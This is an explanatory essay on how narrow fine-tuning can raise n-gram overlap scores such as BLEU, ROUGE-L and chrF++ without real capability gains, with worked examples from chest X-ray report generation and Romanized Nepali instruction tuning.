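# Why narrow fine-tuning can raise n-gram overlap scores without better understanding

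## How overlap scores work and how a narrow fine-tune can raise them

BLEU and ROUGE are automatic scores for machine-generated text, such as a translation, a summary or a medical report. Each counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that the text shares with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same input. For example, "pleural effusion" is a 2-gram, or bigram. Scores of this kind are called overlap scores. They take very little computation, and researchers adopted them first in machine translation and then for many other text-generation tasks.

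A language model acquires its general abilities in a long first training on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter training on a small set of examples, each of which pairs an input with the output the developers want. A fine-tune is narrow if its examples come from one domain or task. Overlap scores can rise sharply after such training. In *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*, Li, Renner and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a medical model on chest X-ray reports and raised its BLEU score from 0.006 to 0.308. They attribute the gain to format and phrasing rather than better diagnosis, which the score alone cannot show.

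Before fine-tuning a model, developers divide their examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to make choices during training, such as when to stop. They hold back the test set until the end and use it to calculate the published score, because a score on the training examples would measure memory as much as skill. *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that one collection of commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes, has 26,208 training examples, 3,000 validation examples and 3,000 test examples.

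Overlap scores depend a good deal on how the examples are split between training and test sets. Most work on commit messages splits them at random, so messages from the same project and period appear in both sets. When Tao and colleagues put only later messages in the test set, scores were much lower, and they also fell when the test messages came from projects absent from training. A test set from the same narrow corpus as the training set contains new examples, but they share the corpus's headings, stock sentences and usual length.

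### The formulas

In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, built their score up from precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Plain precision is easy to cheat. Against the reference "the cat is on the mat", the output "the the the the the the the" has a one-word precision of 7/7. They therefore clip the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference, which brings the silly output down to 2/7. For a whole test set the clipped precision is

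p_n = (clipped n-gram matches, summed over all outputs) / (all n-grams in all outputs)

BLEU sums the counts over the entire test set before dividing, so it is not an average of sentence scores. It then takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, because precision falls roughly exponentially as n grows and single words would dominate an arithmetic mean. As a result, the whole score is zero if any one of the precisions is zero.

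Precision has a second weakness, which is that a very short output can have a perfect one. "Of the" would score 2/2 and 1/1 against any reference that contains those words in that order. Hence the brevity penalty BP, where c is the total length of the outputs and r the total length of the references (with several references per item, the one closest in length counts):

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

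BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

A BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100 and report it in BLEU points. It is not the percentage of content that is correct. In the original experiments, a human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four, and the best of three commercial translation systems scored 0.0930 against two.

ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed for judging summaries, drops the requirement that matching words stand next to each other. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and an output of n words,

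R = LCS / m,  P = LCS / n,  F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

R is recall, the share of the reference that the output recovers, and P is precision. With β = 1 the formula gives F1, which weights the two equally, while a large β puts more weight on recall. Lin illustrates the measure with the reference "police killed the gunman". The output "police kill the gunman" gets 0.75, and "the gunman kill police" still gets 0.5, even though it swaps the killer and the victim.

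### One sentence, scored by hand

Chest X-ray reports often contain sentences like this nine-word example, shown in lower case and without punctuation: "there is no evidence of pleural effusion or pneumothorax". A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air in the same space. Output A drops "no", which reverses the meaning. Output B has roughly the right meaning in different words. Output C leaves out only "evidence of", and is a correct sentence in normal radiology wording.

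| Output | Meaning | p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4 | BP | BLEU | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: there is evidence of pleural effusion or pneumothorax | reversed | 8/8, 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| B: neither fluid nor air is seen around the lungs | roughly right | 1/9, 0/8, 0/7, 0/6 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| C: there is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax | right | 7/7, 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

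All eight words in A occur in the reference. Because "no" is missing, one bigram ("is evidence"), two 3-grams and two 4-grams don't match the reference. The product of the four precisions is 0.343, and its fourth root is 0.765. Multiplying by the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 9/8) = 0.88, gives a BLEU of 0.68. The longest common subsequence is the whole output, so recall is 8/9, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.94. B shares only the word "is" with the reference and has no matching bigrams, so its BLEU is zero.

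That zero depends on the version of the formula. Tao and colleagues compared three BLEU variants from work on commit messages, one of which applies smoothing by adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of every precision beyond the first. Smoothing would raise B to about 0.12 and A to about 0.71, leaving their order unchanged. I think C is more instructive. A correct report in a radiologist's own idiom scores 0.45, while a false one scores 0.68, because two harmless missing words break more n-grams than one missing word that makes the report false.

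Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, trace this to Bleu's equal weighting of all words, so omitting a content word lowers the score no more than omitting a function word. Bleu also constrains word order only loosely. For one 18-word translation, they counted at least 40,320 rearrangements with a similar score. They also compare two translations from a 2005 evaluation. One matched 27 single words and ten 4-grams of the references but failed to convey that an Iranian official would boycott a conference. Two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy. The other matched 24 single words and twelve 4-grams and did convey the boycott, using "will not attend" instead of "would boycott". The judges gave it 5 and 4.

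Other scores reduce this problem to different degrees. *CHRF++* (Popović, 2017) introduced chrF++, which averages precision and recall over runs of one to six characters and one or two words, then combines them in an F-score with β = 2. Because chrF++ matches characters as well as words, it gives partial credit to an inflected form of the right word. Learned metrics go further by replacing counting with a neural model. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) presents such a model, trained on human judgments of translations. The model converts the source text, the output and the reference into numerical vectors and predicts a quality rating from them. On English-to-Czech translation, its best version reached a correlation of 0.603 with human preferences, against 0.364 for BLEU.

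*Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports a similar ordering, with BLEU close to random for Spanish into Esperanto. Learned metrics are not always more reliable, though. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, a large comparison of evaluation methods, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that chrF, the version of Popović's score that doesn't count whole-word matches, outranked recent trained metrics on individual segments. They also found that current automatic evaluators can reward fluent text with irrelevant content.

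### Why training pulls output towards stock phrases

Fine-tuning on written examples usually means training the model to predict the next word of each one. For an input x and a target text w_1, w_2, … w_T, the training adjusts the weights so as to lower

loss = − Σ log q(w_t | x, w_1 … w_(t−1))

where q is the probability that the model assigns to the word that actually comes next. Suppose that the model can extract nothing from an X-ray about whether a pneumothorax is present. The loss is then lowest when the model's probability for each continuation equals the frequency of that continuation in the training corpus. Frequent phrases get high probabilities whether or not the image supports them.

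The corpus that Li and colleagues used suggests how lopsided those frequencies can be. An automatic labelling tool found 58,631 denials of pneumothorax, 17,879 affirmations and 2,418 uncertain mentions. These are counts of findings, not phrases, but about 74 per cent of them are denials. A system that always picks the most probable continuation can therefore produce a denial every time.

Such a habit can produce high overlap scores. For example, suppose the reference reports for three of four X-rays read "there is no evidence of pleural effusion or pneumothorax", and the fourth reads "there is evidence of pleural effusion or pneumothorax". A program that ignores the images and prints the negative sentence four times misses the only patient with a finding, yet it gets a BLEU score of 0.92, with pooled precisions of 35/36, 30/32, 25/28 and 21/24 and no brevity penalty. Real reports are longer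 and more varied, so a fixed text would score much lower on them, but the same habit would still tend to raise the score.

The training can also improve how well the model reads X-rays, since using the image better lowers the loss too. But in the two sentences above, eight words are the same whatever the X-ray shows, and only "no" depends on it. Most of the possible improvement in both the loss and the overlap score therefore comes from getting those eight words right.

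### Three causes of an inflated gain

A model can move closer to the references in several ways without getting better at the task. One is *format learning*, in which the model learns their layout, language, length and section order. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model gives a 40-word explanation that includes the nine-word reference sentence verbatim, and none of the other 31 words earns a match. Its precisions are 9/40, 8/39, 7/38 and 6/37, and its BLEU score is 0.19. If fine-tuning teaches it to give only the reference sentence, the score rises to 1, even though the finding was right both times. A prompt asking for a single sentence might have achieved the same. The gain is therefore more fairly measured against a prompted baseline, which is the model before fine-tuning with a prompt that describes or shows the layout, language and length the evaluators want.

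*Style matching* covers the references' usual wording and choice of content as well as their layout. A model that produces Output C can raise its score from 0.45 to 1 by learning to insert "evidence of", without changing what it tells the doctor. Learning which normal findings a hospital's radiologists usually mention can also raise the score. These habits are harder to describe in a prompt than a list of headings, so comparing against a prompted baseline removes only part of their effect.

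Style and substance can be hard to separate. For example, "no evidence of" and "cannot exclude" differ both in wording and in how sure the radiologist is. A model's overlap score can rise because it has learned something about X-rays that tells it when each phrase is apt, but it can also rise because the model has learned only how often each phrase occurs.

*Contamination* means that the training data contains test inputs, test references or close paraphrases of either. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* for test examples that end up in a model's initial, general training data, but a fine-tuning set can also contain them. A model that reproduces a memorised report gets a perfect score on that item without using the X-ray. Researchers can look for contamination by searching the training data for long strings from the test set, which catches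 copies more readily than paraphrases.

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so the workable definition of better understanding is a *capability gain*, meaning an improvement that persists on new items and when wording and layout are controlled. Kocyigit and colleagues apply the new-items test to translation. They point out that test sentences with their translations are good training examples, so a model that has seen them might really translate better. If so, it should also improve on other test sets of the same task that it has not seen, and they check this by comparing a 2023 test set with one from 2024.

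For the X-ray example, evidence of better understanding would have to come from new patients and from a score that doesn't depend on wording, such as whether each report is correct about the presence or absence of a pneumothorax. The fine-tuned model would have to beat the prompted baseline both on patients who have the condition and on those who don't, because a model that had only learned to deny the condition in every report would fail on the patients who have it.

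### Comparing a model with its former self

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU as a quick substitute for human judges, so that developers of translation systems could check the effect of daily changes and "weed out bad ideas from good ideas". Their evidence for that use was good. They scored three commercial systems and two human translators on 500 sentences from news stories, and BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of judges who knew only English and at 0.96 with those of native Chinese speakers.

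They knew that the score could be wrong for single sentences. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They argued that such accidents cancel out over a whole corpus if "all systems are treated similarly" and the references come from several translators with different styles. They added that a single reference per sentence could be enough if the references did not all come from the same translator.

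Both conditions are harder to meet when comparing a model before and after a narrow fine-tune. The fine-tuned model has trained on thousands of texts in the references' style and the original has not, so their phrasing differs in the same direction across the whole test set. A larger test set measures this difference more precisely but doesn't remove it. A narrow corpus also tends to have a house style, which is close to having a single translator.

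Callison-Burch and colleagues list tracking "broad, incremental changes to a single system" among the proper uses of BLEU. It is reasonable to argue that this includes comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, since a fine-tuned model is the same model with adjusted weights. The argument holds for two versions saved late in the same fine-tune, or for two models trained on the same data with different settings, because both have had a similar chance to learn the references' style. It is much weaker for comparing the general model with the fine-tuned one, because learning that style may be most of the change.

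Callison-Burch and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this situation, though for another purpose. They trained two statistical translation systems on the proceedings of the European Parliament and compared them with Systran, a general-purpose system that uses hand-written rules. The test set was 2,000 held-out sentence pairs from the same proceedings. One of the statistical systems had only 1/64 of the training data, yet its BLEU score was slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges then rated translations of 300 sentences, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran's quality. The experiment shows that a system trained on the same kind of text as the test set can lead on BLEU without a matching lead in quality. Because the systems also differed in method, it cannot show how much of the result came from method and how much from exposure to the corpus.

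BLEU has weaker support outside translation. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. The correlations for whole translation systems were mostly 0.70 or higher, but those for individual texts and for systems that generate text other than translations were poor. Correlations also varied widely within translation, from 0.12 to 0.90 across ten annual evaluations of German-to-English news translation. Only one of the 34 papers compared the BLEU scores of whole systems with how well people performed a task using the output, and all of its correlations were low or negative.

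## Radiology reports and the five-section format

Li and colleagues wanted a chest X-ray model to write more like a radiologist. They argued that research had concentrated on diagnostic accuracy, while generated reports still differed from real ones in structure, word choice and expressions of doubt. They used MedGemma-4B, a freely downloadable medical model from Google that has about four billion parameters and accepts images and text. The reports came from CheXpert Plus, a Stanford collection of 223,462 chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

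### Deriving the style rules

They first looked for distinct styles in the corpus. A language model trained on clinical text turned 2,000 randomly chosen reports into numerical vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorted these into five groups. One group held 1,529 reports, so most of the corpus may be fairly uniform. However, the groups differed in the diseases they mentioned as well as in style. The smallest group, with 32 reports, has the label −1, which this algorithm normally gives to items that fit no group, so there may be only four groups.

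Li and colleagues wrote the style rules by adapting a method called inverse constitutional AI. Normally, a language model reads pairs of texts, along with a record of which one people preferred, and proposes principles that would explain the choices. Li and colleagues had no such record, so they gave the model pairs of radiologists' reports and asked it what each pair had in common. After merging duplicates, they had a "constitution" that calls for brevity, numbered lists and impersonal language, and recommends phrases such as "no significant change" and "recommend clinical correlation".

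Li and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma-4B on 25,245 pairs of X-rays and reports, using a fixed prompt that contained the constitution and instructions to write five named sections. On 2,000 unseen images, BLEU-4, which measures overlap in runs of up to four words, rose from 0.006 to 0.308, and ROUGE-L rose from 0.171 to 0.484. They cautiously treat the gain as style alignment only, because the untuned model's format didn't match the references, and even an accurate report would score near zero if it used other headings and phrasing.

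The paper gives the constitution too much credit. Every training example included the same constitution, and there was no second model trained without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 25,245 reports might have produced the same gain, since the reports themselves show the style.

### What an X-ray can tell each section

The table lists what the prompt requires in each section, alongside an invented reference and an invented output. Both examples are much shorter than real reports and omit the date.

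| Section | Required content | Invented reference | Invented output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | type and date of examination | chest x-ray one view | chest x-ray one view |
| History | age, sex and reason for the examination | 60 year old man with cough | 70 year old woman with pain |
| Comparison | earlier images, or a fixed sentence if there are none | no prior imaging available | no prior imaging available |
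| Impression | numbered findings, most urgent first | 1 large left pneumothorax | 1 no acute abnormality |
| Summary | one of three fixed labels | critical | no significant abnormality |

Only the impression and the summary depend mainly on what the X-ray shows. The image shows the view and may hint at the patient's age and sex, but a model cannot use it to determine the date, the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray or whether the patient has had earlier ones.

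The invented output misses a large pneumothorax and gets the patient wrong. Yet without the headings, its 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 12/21, 8/20, 5/19 and 3/18, for a BLEU score of 0.32, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 0.308. Its ROUGE-L F1 is 0.60. If the markers that open and close each section count as words, BLEU rises to 0.49 and ROUGE-L to 0.73. Real impressions are longer, so stock text would make up a smaller share of a real report, but the example shows that an output with a dangerous error can still get a score of this size.

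Other groups have removed the parts that a model would have to guess. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Style-Aware Radiology Report Generation with RadGraph and Few-Shot Prompting*, kept only the findings and impression sections of their reports because the rest contains details, such as patient demographics, that can't readily be determined from the image. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a fine-tuning test in which the model received the reason for the examination as an input and was asked to write only the findings and impression.

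Li and colleagues prompted the model to use comparative words such as "stable", "improved" and "unchanged", although a single image cannot show whether anything has changed. Where those words are common in the reference reports, guessing them can raise the overlap score. The constitution also includes an instruction not to speculate, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction to use comparative words.

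### Why a 5,000 per cent rise says little

Li and colleagues report a 5,000 per cent increase in BLEU-4 and a 183 per cent increase in ROUGE-L. The absolute gains are nearly the same, at 0.302 and 0.313. The percentages differ so much because the BLEU-4 baseline is only 0.006, while the ROUGE-L baseline is 0.171. The BLEU-4 baseline is also rounded too coarsely to give a precise percentage. Its true value could be anywhere from 0.0055 to 0.0065, which puts the increase between about 4,600 and 5,500 per cent.

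BLEU-4 baselines are especially likely to be tiny, because the score uses a geometric mean that falls towards zero when few four-word sequences match. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the untuned MedGemma-4B a BLEU score of 0.070 on another chest X-ray collection. Rising from 0.070 to 0.308 would be an increase of 340 per cent. The comparison is loose because the references differ, but it shows how much the percentage depends on the baseline.

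The final scores are also surprisingly high. *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* (2026) reports a BLEU-4 of 0.102 and a ROUGE-L of 0.278 for a later MedGemma of similar size after training on CheXpert Plus. The older model's higher scores more plausibly reflect a difference in the sections scored, with more predictable text in the five-section format, than an ability to read X-rays three times as well. Differences in the test sets or the scoring could also contribute.

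### The missing controls

Li and colleagues do not say whether the untuned model received the five-section prompt. If it didn't, its near-zero score partly reflects the missing instructions, and prompting alone might have closed much of the gap. If it did, fine-tuning taught the model a format it had failed to produce on request, which would be a more useful result but still format learning.

They also do not say whether they kept each patient's X-rays together when they split the data, so an unseen image could belong to a patient whose other X-rays are in the training set. Someone in intensive care may have many X-rays with nearly identical reports, and Yan and colleagues had to remove duplicates and near-duplicates by hand when choosing reports for a reader test. A model trained on one of a patient's reports could reproduce much of the next one. Nothing suggests this was the main cause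 of the gain, but the published design cannot rule it out.

The most important omission is any clinical score or review by radiologists, and Li and colleagues themselves call for both before anyone draws conclusions about clinical use. They could have computed a clinical score with the CheXbert labelling program, which they used to count findings in the radiologists' reports, but they did not report running it on the generated ones. The *MedGemma Technical Report* gives a small example of human review, in which one radiologist compared generated and original reports for 306 cases with the X-ray in view. The radiologist judged that 81 per cent of the generated reports would have led to the same clinical decision or a better one, but knew which reports were generated.

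### Scoring findings instead of wording

CheXbert labels each of 14 categories in a report, such as pneumothorax or fracture, as present, absent or uncertain. Researchers run it on the generated report and on the reference, then calculate how well the labels agree. Differences in wording alone affect the result only if they cause CheXbert to mislabel a report. In the earlier nine-word example, dropping "no" would make the labels for effusion and pneumothorax wrong, although the report's BLEU score was 0.68. The comparison misses errors outside the 14 categories.

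RadGraph F1 covers more, because a trained program extracts anatomical terms and observations from each report, marks observations as present, absent or uncertain, and links the terms with relations such as "located at". The score is the F1 overlap between the terms and relations from the two reports. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) describes GREEN, which instead uses a language model to match the findings in the two reports and sort the errors into six types, including false findings, missing findings and wrong locations.

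None of this removes style completely. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite reference reports in other styles that radiologists commonly use, for example by condensing the normal findings. Radiologists checked 480 rewritten reports and found only six that differed enough from the originals to risk a different clinical decision, yet the scores changed considerably. One generated report missed a granuloma, a small nodule, but correctly described the pleura (the lining of the lungs) as normal. Its GREEN score was 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against a rewrite that summarised the normal findings in broader terms.

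RadGraph F1 was even more sensitive on average, because it requires the extracted terms to match exactly. CRIMSON, another language-model judge, was the most stable score, and it ignores normal findings by design. CheXbert F1 also did well when Jeong and colleagues tested whether rewriting the references changed the ranking of models. CheXbert F1 is therefore a sensible first check for a fine-tune meant to change style.

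The *MedGemma Technical Report* explains that Google measured RadGraph F1 on an earlier version of the model because the finished one wrote in a more general style, which lowers the score. A rise in RadGraph F1 after fine-tuning is better evidence of improved content than a rise in BLEU, but part of the rise may still come from learning the references' vocabulary.

Overlap scores carry some information about what radiologists prefer. RadCliQ, an index calibrated to radiologists' preferences, includes BLEU alongside RadGraph, CheXbert and a general measure of similarity in meaning. But according to research that Li and colleagues cite, BLEU and ROUGE alone do not reliably track radiologists' preferences or diagnostic correctness. They also cite *ReEvalMed*, a 2025 study by another group, which found that reports often score well on standard measures despite clinically significant errors.

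### Overlap and clinical scores for the same model

In a second fine-tuning experiment, *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model for images and text, on reports from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. They removed all references to earlier X-rays from the reports, because a single image cannot support them. BLEU-2 counts only single words and pairs, and all scores are out of 100.

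| Stage | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4.4 | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| After fine-tuning on 120,000 reports | 22.0 | 25.3 | 16.9 |
| After fine-tuning on 13,000 reports with region-by-region findings | 14.9 | 23.2 | 20.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 23.4 | 28.5 | 27.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning multiplied BLEU-2 by five and raised RadGraph F1 by a little over half. So the model probably learned something about X-rays, but far less than its BLEU score suggests.

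At the next stage, the model learned to list regions of the chest with their findings before writing its report. RadGraph F1 rose by a fifth, while BLEU-2 fell by a third. Musinguzi and colleagues attribute the drop in BLEU-2 to shorter reports and the brevity penalty. A developer who selected models by BLEU would have rejected this version.

The final stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training favours those with higher rewards. After this stage, BLEU-2 was only 1.4 points higher than after the first fine-tune, but RadGraph F1 was 11 points higher. This clinical gain should be discounted somewhat, because RadGraph F1 was part of the reward.

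*GreenRFM* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between BLEU-4 and clinical F1 for CT scans, in a test that changed only the image-reading component of a report generator. The component with the highest BLEU-4 (0.3716) had a clinical F1 of 0.192, while another had a lower BLEU-4 but a clinical F1 of 0.234.

The five-section model may also have gained some clinical accuracy, as Qwen did after its first fine-tune, but we can't assume it did. According to *Beyond Fluency* (2026), fine-tuning MedGemma-4B directly on the text of spine MRI reports made it worse, and it began to mention vertebrae that don't exist. Training the same model on individual findings improved its scores.

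### Convincing style without a higher score

Yan and colleagues used two models to separate content from style. The first generated a bare list of findings from the X-ray, in RadGraph's terms. The second, GPT-3.5, turned that list into a report using up to ten examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting). Their baseline had the same design as the first model but was trained to write the full report directly.

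The direct model had the higher BLEU score, 0.184 against 0.162 for the two-step system with no examples. The two-step system was better on content, with a RadGraph F1 of 0.228 against 0.186. Adding ten examples raised its BLEU score to 0.180, while its RadGraph F1 barely changed, at 0.224. The findings came from the same first model and only the examples changed, so this comparison is close to a direct measurement of style matching.

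For the reader test, four radiologists wrote reports in their usual styles, and the system imitated each of them. Three physicians then tried to pick out the generated report in 23 sets, each containing three reports by one radiologist and one by the system. They succeeded 20.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

In a small test, the physicians did no better than chance at identifying the generated report. Li and colleagues summarise this as generated reports being indistinguishable in over 75 per cent of cases, which makes the result sound stronger than it is, because random guessing would also miss the generated report 75 per cent of the time. The physicians were also judging authorship, not whether the findings were right.

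Still, the system wrote convincingly in a radiologist's style without beating the direct model on BLEU. The reader test used new reports by the four radiologists, whereas the BLEU scores used the original hospital reports. The two results are compatible because a report can be typical of a radiologist without matching one particular reference.

### The practical value of a format

A hospital may still want exactly what the five-section fine-tune provides. Li and colleagues note that failure to communicate results clearly is one of the three most common grounds for malpractice suits against radiologists. A fixed order with urgent findings first could help a busy doctor. *Using Large Language Models To Translate Machine Results To Human Results* (2025) notes that language models tend to describe anatomy at length while radiologists write briefly about abnormalities, and argues that efficient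 clinical work will require fine-tuning for the shorter style. Jeong and colleagues accept that following local conventions may be part of a report's quality.

This is a good argument for teaching the format, and on this view the rise in BLEU reflects a better product. But the value depends on the content being right. "No prior imaging available" fits the format, yet it is false for a patient who had an X-ray last week. Overlap with old reports is also an indirect measure of usefulness. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models in radiology* (2023) describes a more direct one, in which 16 radiologists chose between generated and original reports and took part in an error-correction task. A hospital could also measure how long each correction takes, and compare the fine-tuned model with the original model given the same five-section prompt.

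## Romanized Nepali and the choice of baseline

The radiology study left it unclear whether the untuned model knew what format to use. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026), the researchers never told the untuned models which language to answer in. Nepali is usually written in the Devanagari script, but online many people type it in Latin letters, with no standard spelling. The researchers fine-tuned three small open models to answer in this form: Llama-3.2-3B from Meta, Qwen2.5-3B from Alibaba and Gemma-2-2B from Google. All three are base models, which have had general training but no training in following instructions.

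The examples came from a Nepali translation of Alpaca, a public set of English instructions and answers. A program converted the Devanagari text into Latin letters. Half of the instructions were in English and half in Romanized Nepali, but every reference answer was in Romanized Nepali. Each model trained on 9,000 examples and then answered 1,000 test items. The models' chrF++ scores rose from 10–14 to 29–31 out of 100. No instruction appears in both the training and test sets, and only three answers do, so copying answers from the training set cannot explain the gain.

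BLEU rose too, but stayed below 7 out of 100 in every run. Each question has many acceptable answers but only one reference answer in the test, so four-word matches are rare. The radiology fine-tune, which was tested against far more predictable references, reached a BLEU of 31.

### Answers in the wrong language

Pant and colleagues wrote a program that checks every output for obvious faults. It flags an output as English-like if at least 15 per cent of its words are on a list of 111 common English words. It flags copying if the first line repeats a line of the prompt, and a loop if at least half of the lines repeat earlier ones.

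They tested each untuned model with two prompt formats. The Alpaca prompt is the fine-tuning template, which introduces the instruction and marks where the response should begin. The bare prompt contains only the instruction and any accompanying text. The counts below are out of 1,000 outputs, though some were too short for the English and loop checks.

| Model and prompt | chrF++ | English-like | Copied | Loops | Empty |
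|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Alpaca | 13.65 | 923 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, bare | 11.45 | 608 | 3 | 29 | 91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Alpaca | 12.51 | 543 | 135 | 24 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, bare | 12.65 | 641 | 22 | 110 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Alpaca | 10.13 | 830 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, bare | 10.96 | 877 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Nine fine-tuned runs | 28.64–31.42 | 0–2 | 4–20 | 0–2 | 0 |

Between 54 and 92 per cent of the untuned models' outputs were English-like. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the faults, reducing them to about their rate in the references. The audit doesn't check whether an answer is right, so a fluent but false answer in Nepali passes.

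### How much a change of language is worth

The references have an unusual spelling as well as a particular language. The conversion program spells each Devanagari word in exactly one way and keeps a final vowel that most people drop, so "Nepal" becomes "nepala". Suppose a test item asks for the capital of Nepal, and the reference is "nepalako rajadhani kathamadaum ho". Four invented answers would get these scores:

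| Answer | Correct? | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| the capital of nepal is kathmandu | yes | 16 |
| nepalko rajdhani kathmandu ho | yes | 38 |
| nepalako rajadhani pokhara ho | no | 58 |
| nepalako rajadhani kathamadaum ho | yes | 100 |

Changing from English to an informal Romanized spelling adds 22 points, and adopting the program's spelling adds another 62, without changing the answer. The answer that names the wrong city scores higher than two correct ones. A four-word answer exaggerates these differences, but the example shows that language and spelling could produce a gain as large as the one in the study.

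It is harder to say how much of the gain they did produce. *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt* (Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) offers a rough guide, because it scored reference translations against the wrong sentences. Unrelated text in the right language got a chrF++ of 11.5 in English and 9.3 to 10.8 in Uralic languages. The untuned models started at about that level. If unrelated Nepali text scored similarly, simply writing in Nepali would not be enough to reach 30. But the Uralic test used short sentences, while the Nepali references average 41 words, and longer texts share more letter sequences by chance.

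The bigger unknown is how well the untuned models would have answered in Nepali if asked to. Some of their English answers may have been correct, and translating those into Nepali would raise the score without adding any knowledge. In an earlier study, *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs*, Rimal and Rimal (2026) fine-tuned three larger models on similar data. They reported that the untuned Qwen3-8B understood the questions but answered in English or Devanagari, which is weak evidence that the same happened here.

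Pant and colleagues acknowledge that their gains combine the effects of switching language and learning the task. They cannot measure either effect because they had no prompted baseline. They could also have separated the two by translating the untuned models' English answers into Nepali, running them through the same conversion program and scoring the result.

Examples in a prompt can greatly affect which language a model answers in. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, gave a base model English prompts that asked for an answer in another language. Only 1.1 per cent of its responses were entirely in the requested language. A question-and-answer template raised this to 20.9 per cent, one worked example to 90.7 per cent and five examples to 95.0 per cent, with no training. The examples were not in the requested language, so the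 model must already have been able to write it.

That model had 35 billion parameters, and the languages, such as French and Japanese, were widely used. A model a tenth of the size might do much worse in Romanized Nepali. Still, given this result, an English answer doesn't prove that a base model can't write the other language.

### Which model gained most

Rimal and Rimal compared models by "adaptation headroom", the score after fine-tuning minus the score before, and argued that models with a weaker start have more capacity to adapt. But the models' final chrF++ scores were fairly close together, so those that started lower were bound to gain more. Mistral-7B started at 4.95 and gained 19.00 points, Llama-3.1-8B started at 8.15 and gained 18.82, and Qwen3-8B started at 13.10 and gained 14.37.

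The starting scores were also low because the untuned models often failed to answer. Of the ten questions that Rimal and Rimal examined by hand, the untuned Llama gave no response to six. The untuned Mistral returned a blank line for five and off-topic English for the rest.

Pant and colleagues tested the idea more directly by measuring each gain from two baselines. They added Llama-3.1-8B to their three smaller models.

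| Model | Fine-tuned chrF++ | Gain from Alpaca prompt | Gain from bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.19 | 21.30 | 17.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.02 | 18.89 | 18.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.51 | 18.00 | 17.86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.61 | 16.95 | 19.16 |

Llama-3.1-8B gains the most when the baseline is the untuned model with the Alpaca prompt and the least when it is the untuned model with the bare prompt, although its fine-tuned score is the same in both comparisons. Qwen2.5-3B goes from the smallest gain to the largest. Empty answers probably explain part of this reversal. With the Alpaca prompt, the untuned Llama gave 141 empty answers and the untuned Qwen gave none. With the bare prompt, Llama gave 14 and Qwen gave 91.

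Llama's last place is uncertain because three of the four gains measured from the bare prompt are within 0.3 points of each other. But changing only the untuned model's prompt shrinks Llama's gain by 3.5 points. A developer who chose a model by its gain would therefore be choosing partly by how much a template lowered the untuned model's score. The fine-tuned scores are a better basis for comparison.

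### Bits per byte

Overlap scores depend on the one answer a model happens to write. Pant and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that each model assigns to the reference answer. They calculated the loss that fine-tuning lowers, but on the test references and with logarithms to base 2, and divided it by the references' length:

bits per byte = − Σ log₂ q(w_t | x, w_1 … w_(t−1)) / (length of the references in bytes)

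The sum runs over all the test references. Models split text into pieces called tokens, whose sizes differ between models, so averages per token would not be comparable. Dividing by the number of bytes avoids this problem. In plain Latin text, each byte is one character.

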